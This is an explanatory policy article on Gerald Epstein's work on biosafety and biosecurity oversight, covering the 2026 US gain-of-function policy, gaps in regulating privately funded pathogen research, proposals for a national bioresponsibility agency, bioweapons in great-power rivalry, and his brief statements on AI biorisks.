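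Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, said the rules could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expected a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported both comments in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

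The change was still under way in early December 2026. OSTP had set deadlines of October 18 for creating the review body and November 17 for agencies to issue guidance. Research institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up review committees. The suspensions ordered in 2025 remain in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. They affect 40 projects, according to Huxiu, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

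## What has he argued since leaving the White House in 2018?

Since 2018, Epstein has mainly argued that rules on dangerous pathogen research should apply no matter who funds the work. The P3CO guidance he helped write covered only federally funded projects. In February 2023, while still at the National Defense University, he addressed projects without federal funding in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

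### Privately funded research

Epstein (2023) opened *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* with a 2018 announcement by Canadian academics with drug-industry funding. They had synthesized horsepox, a virus that no longer exists in nature and is closely related to smallpox. They wanted to make a vaccine that would infect people and protect them without spreading or causing disease. Epstein pointed out that the same techniques could readily have produced a pathogen able to start a pandemic. The work also raised the question of whether smallpox itself had become easier to make.

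The horsepox case is good evidence that private money can pay for this kind of capability, but it doesn't show that any company wants to create a pandemic pathogen. Epstein told Undark in 2024 that he was not sure such work was happening in the private sector.

The available numbers do not settle the matter. In their 2025 white paper, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues cited an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. About a quarter of that, or 6 percent of the total, has no federal oversight. These figures include much work that poses little risk to the public. Epstein and his colleagues suggested that research on pandemic pathogens was probably rarer in the private sector because it has few commercial uses. They also broke down the 2024 survey of biosafety officers. Of the 63 who thought their workplace might create enhanced pathogens, 53 worked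 at institutions with federal funding, so at most ten worked elsewhere.

Most federal rules apply only to institutions that take federal money. The main exception is the select agent program, which Congress created and which covers anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin. In the white paper's example of research the program doesn't cover, a well-meaning but reckless scientist uses private money to look for more transmissible forms of the MERS coronavirus, which kills about 35 percent of people with reported infections. In January 2025 no federal authority could have stopped the work or imposed safety standards on it, apart from basic protections for employees.

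Epstein is especially concerned about how this affects the police. He told Undark that keeping a barrel of anthrax in a basement without permission is a crime, so the police can investigate if a worried neighbor calls. If the neighbor reports home experiments on a pandemic pathogen that is not on the list, the police may have no crime to investigate. He wants a law against such unreviewed work, even if no drug company would ever consider doing it.

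The gap is narrower than the anthrax example may suggest. At an April 2025 event, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Building Resilience* (2025), Epstein accepted that there are many other ways to break the law with biology. Police can already investigate a suspected terrorist, but someone who is careless and means no harm is a harder case.

A case from Reedley, California, supports part of his argument. In December 2022 a city official found an illegal facility in a supposedly empty warehouse, with nearly a thousand mice and samples of about 20 infectious agents. The FBI investigated, found no evidence of terrorism and handed the case back to local officials. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) concluded from the labels that there were no select agents, and decided it had no authority to help with testing or cleanup. The samples were destroyed without a thorough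 investigation. But the case is better evidence of confusion among agencies than of secret pathogen research, because the company had little laboratory equipment and its main business seems to have been packaging fraudulent test kits.

Epstein has suggested three remedies: new legislation, wider use of existing regulations, and closer scrutiny by liability insurers. An institution whose research caused an outbreak could face enormous compensation claims, so its insurer would have a reason to check its safety precautions. Epstein thought that a laboratory working with a pandemic agent could hardly argue that a pandemic was unforeseeable.

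Switzerland already requires laboratories doing moderate- or high-risk work to carry 20 million francs of insurance against harm to people and property. That could cover a local accident but not a pandemic. Sella Nevo of RAND, another speaker at the Brookings event, put the harm from COVID-19 at more than $60 trillion. Claimants would also have to prove which laboratory was responsible, and some large institutions insure themselves, so no outside insurer would check their work.

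Epstein has doubts about legislation too. He called it "a pretty blunt instrument" for a fast-moving field, because Congress usually lacks the technical knowledge to write detailed rules. Correcting a mistake in a law takes another law, and Congress now passes too few to count on getting one. Yet he believes only legislation can reach research without federal funding. Congress could address the problem by passing a law that creates an expert agency and lets it write and revise the rules. The 2025 white paper proposed such an agency.

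### A bioresponsibility authority

Epstein wrote the paper with Robert Kadlec, who had been the senior health official for emergency preparedness in the first Trump administration, and with Ben Snyder, Josh Wentzel and Gerald Parker of Texas A&M University's Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center. Other experts had already proposed a national agency for biosafety and biosecurity, but the center's *An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research* described the new paper as the most detailed exploration of the idea to date.

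The authors argued that the existing rules were burdensome and incomplete. At least eight programs in four agencies shared the core work, and inspectors from different agencies sometimes repeated the same checks. One laboratory told the authors that it spent more than $1 million and a thousand hours of staff time a year on compliance. There was also little evidence about which precautions worked. In a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections, the immediate cause of 80 percent was unknown.

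Under their plan, a researcher or institution would notify the authority of any project that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The authority would decide whether the project fell under the rules. If it did, work could not begin until the authority had weighed the benefits against the risks and given permission, possibly with extra safety conditions. The rules would apply whoever paid for the research, and would also cover pathogens that threaten animals or plants. Institutions could review less dangerous dual-use research themselves, and the authority would overrule them only for an egregious mistake.

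The authority would also look for unreported work. It could scan scientific papers for projects that should have gone through review. It would collect sales data on products with few uses outside dangerous pathogen research, such as protective suits for the highest-security laboratories, but not on ordinary equipment such as centrifuges. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to check both their customers and the sequences they order. In 2007 Epstein and his co-authors had listed similar checks as options without recommending any, but the 2025 paper called for a legal requirement.

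Two parts of the organization would be separate from its inspectors. One office would answer technical questions and help local officials in cases like Reedley. Anyone who followed its advice on the rules would have legal protection. The other part, a National Bioresponsibility Incident Board, would collect reports of accidents and near misses. The government could not use a report to punish the person who made it, except in cases such as recklessness, fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. Investigators could still act on evidence they obtained elsewhere.

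The incident board was modeled partly on similar systems in aviation, which are credited with reducing errors. People who fear punishment may hide a small mistake that could have helped others prevent a serious one. However, the board would depend heavily on voluntary reports, and a careful laboratory might report more than a careless one, so the board could not assume that the number of reports reflected the number of accidents.

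The white paper responded to the fear that stricter oversight would hold back science by comparing the United States with three countries that have more unified rules. In 2020 the United States published 874 biomedical and health papers per million people, compared with 1,234 in the United Kingdom, 1,263 in Canada and 2,623 in Switzerland. The comparison shows that unified rules can coexist with productive science, but it is weak evidence of their effect on pathogen research, which accounts for only a small share of those papers.

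### The Commerce Department alternative

In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, made a similar proposal. Its *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* cited the white paper, and Epstein said at Brookings that he and his co-authors had spoken to the commission's staff. The two proposals differed mainly in where the new body would sit.

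| | White paper | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Independent agency reporting to the president | Commerce Department |
| Select agent program | Takes it over | Modernizes and oversees it |
| High-security laboratories | Registration, safety standards and certification | Licensing |
| DNA orders | Mandatory screening | Enforces screening |
| Pandemic pathogen research | Approves or blocks each project, whoever pays | Oversees and updates existing policies |
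| Accident reports | Non-punitive system under a separate board | No-fault system |
| Safety research | Funds it | Funds it |

Epstein welcomed the commission's plan as consistent with his own. He still saw the value of independence. The select agent program, for example, is run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which both do research that the program regulates. They inspect each other's laboratories, but he thought outsiders could still suspect a conflict of interest. He thought putting the body in Commerce would avoid much of this problem because the department has no large life science program. Where to put the body was ultimately a political decision, and he would support Commerce if Congress could agree on it.

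The choice of Commerce was a concession, because the white paper had called for the authority to be separate from any department that "funds, conducts, or promotes life sciences research". The commission chose Commerce partly for its culture of promoting innovation. Commerce may have less reason than a research agency to protect a particular experiment, but it could still be pressed to go easy on an industry it is trying to help. The white paper did allow for a compromise, noting that the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration have considerable independence inside larger departments.

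Jason Bannan, a former senior scientist at the FBI, was more skeptical at the Brookings event. He said the government tends to respond to a crisis by creating a new organization, as it did after September 11, 2001. He would start by making the agencies that award research grants enforce their existing rules, and he asked what they did when a progress report described an alarming result. This could begin immediately without a new law, but it would leave funders to police their own projects and would not cover research without a government grant.

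Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, said that the line between safe and dangerous work can be subtle, and worried that broad regulations may cover many things they were not meant for. He was not against regulation, though, and thought that any risk above zero was probably unacceptable for the small group of experiments in which an accident could start a pandemic.

Bloom's objection has some force against the white paper, which would extend the rules to more pathogens and more laboratories. The suspended tuberculosis projects show how a rule aimed at pandemics can restrict other research. The white paper does include safeguards, such as appeals, exemptions during outbreaks and regular reviews to remove unnecessary requirements, but how well these worked would depend on who ran the authority.

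Epstein proposes addressing this problem by involving researchers in writing the rules. He said the government can force scientists to comply, but the rules won't work well unless scientists understand their purpose and can say when a requirement merely gets in the way. He also pointed out that researchers are the people most likely to be harmed by a laboratory accident. His cooperative approach would not extend to negligence or crime.

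He did not think speed justified abandoning normal procedures. Public comment periods slow new regulations, but they give the people affected a chance to object. He thought the government might find quicker ways to protect the same values. Several biosafety professionals liked the white paper's plan, but some life scientists told its authors that the current system was good enough or that any change would be disruptive.

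The review body in the White House's July 2026 policy is close to what the white paper proposed, but it enforces a ban on funding, whereas the proposed authority could have approved dangerous work for its benefits. The threat of losing federal money also has no effect on laboratories that receive none. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy on privately funded research, including proposals for legislation where existing powers fell short. Making unreviewed private work a crime, as Epstein wants, would still require an act of Congress.

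### Preparing for outbreaks

Epstein also argued at the Brookings event for better tracking of disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government relied heavily on academics who volunteered their time to model its spread. He valued their work but thought a federal agency should be responsible for something so important.

He said some people have reasons not to look for bird flu infections. A false alarm can cost farmers a lot of money, and farmworkers without legal immigration status may avoid doctors. He also warned against assuming that the government could always buy a vaccine as quickly as it did in 2020, because that success had depended on decades of earlier research, which nobody can produce in an emergency.

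### Biological weapons and great-power rivalry

His proposals on research oversight mostly concern accidents and misuse by individuals or small groups, but he had earlier written about the danger from governments. In *Biodefense and the return to great-power competition*, Epstein (2021) started from the 2017 US National Security Strategy, which described Russian and Chinese efforts to reassert their influence and change the international order. He argued that this rivalry made states more likely to develop biological weapons and perhaps use them, a danger that people who worried mainly about terrorists had played down.

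The difference matters for defense because a government can give its weapons program more money, better facilities and more skilled scientists than a terrorist group is likely to have. The United States might therefore need better ways to detect an attack, identify the agent, respond and work out who was responsible. States may also want the weapons for different purposes than terrorists do. Epstein spoke on the same theme at an April 2021 seminar, which is listed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Biodefense and the Return to Great Power Competition* (2021).

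The point about capability is strong, but the claim that an attack has become more likely is harder to support. Rivalry gives a government a motive, but that is not evidence that it has a weapons program. The Soviet Union is a precedent, since it ran a large secret program after joining the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. The evidence on Russia is stronger than that on China. In April 2021 the US State Department assessed that Russia had an offensive program, but said only that some Chinese activities raised concerns about compliance with the treaty.

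Even a state that has such weapons may decide not to use them. As Epstein's 1993 OTA study noted, they are hard to use on a battlefield, and an attack on a nuclear power would risk terrible retaliation. These drawbacks matter less for a secret attack that is hard to trace, which is one reason to invest in identifying attackers.

### What he has said about AI

Epstein's public record on AI is small. In 2020 he and 17 co-authors published *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, a biosecurity article that discusses AI as a tool for tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it. Scientists make different choices when they alter DNA, and machine-learning models can compare the resulting patterns with sequences from known laboratories. This could help investigators after an attack, although a laboratory is hard for a model to identify if its work was not in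 the training data.

In 2022 he and Amy Nelson wrote about AI and the Strategic Support Force, then the branch of the Chinese military responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare. Military technology had been his main field before he turned to biology.

The clearest statements on AI risk under his name are in the 2025 white paper. He and his co-authors warned that AI design tools might help someone create a working equivalent of a regulated toxin that DNA companies would fail to recognize, and that language models might guide people without specialist training through difficult laboratory work. They based these warnings on other people's research. They wanted the new authority to monitor the risks, help pay for safeguards on biological AI models, and study whether some uses of AI in biology should require review.

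At Brookings that April, Epstein moderated the panel that discussed AI. He asked how AI might increase biological risks inside and outside established laboratories, what policies could help, and whether it could improve safety. Nevo's greatest concern was that AI would let many more people do work that once required expert biologists. Rocco Casagrande of Deloitte wanted common standards so that companies that spent money on safety would not lose out to competitors that didn't. Epstein joked that he could not get the panel to disagree about anything, then moved on to supply chains without giving a forecast of his own.
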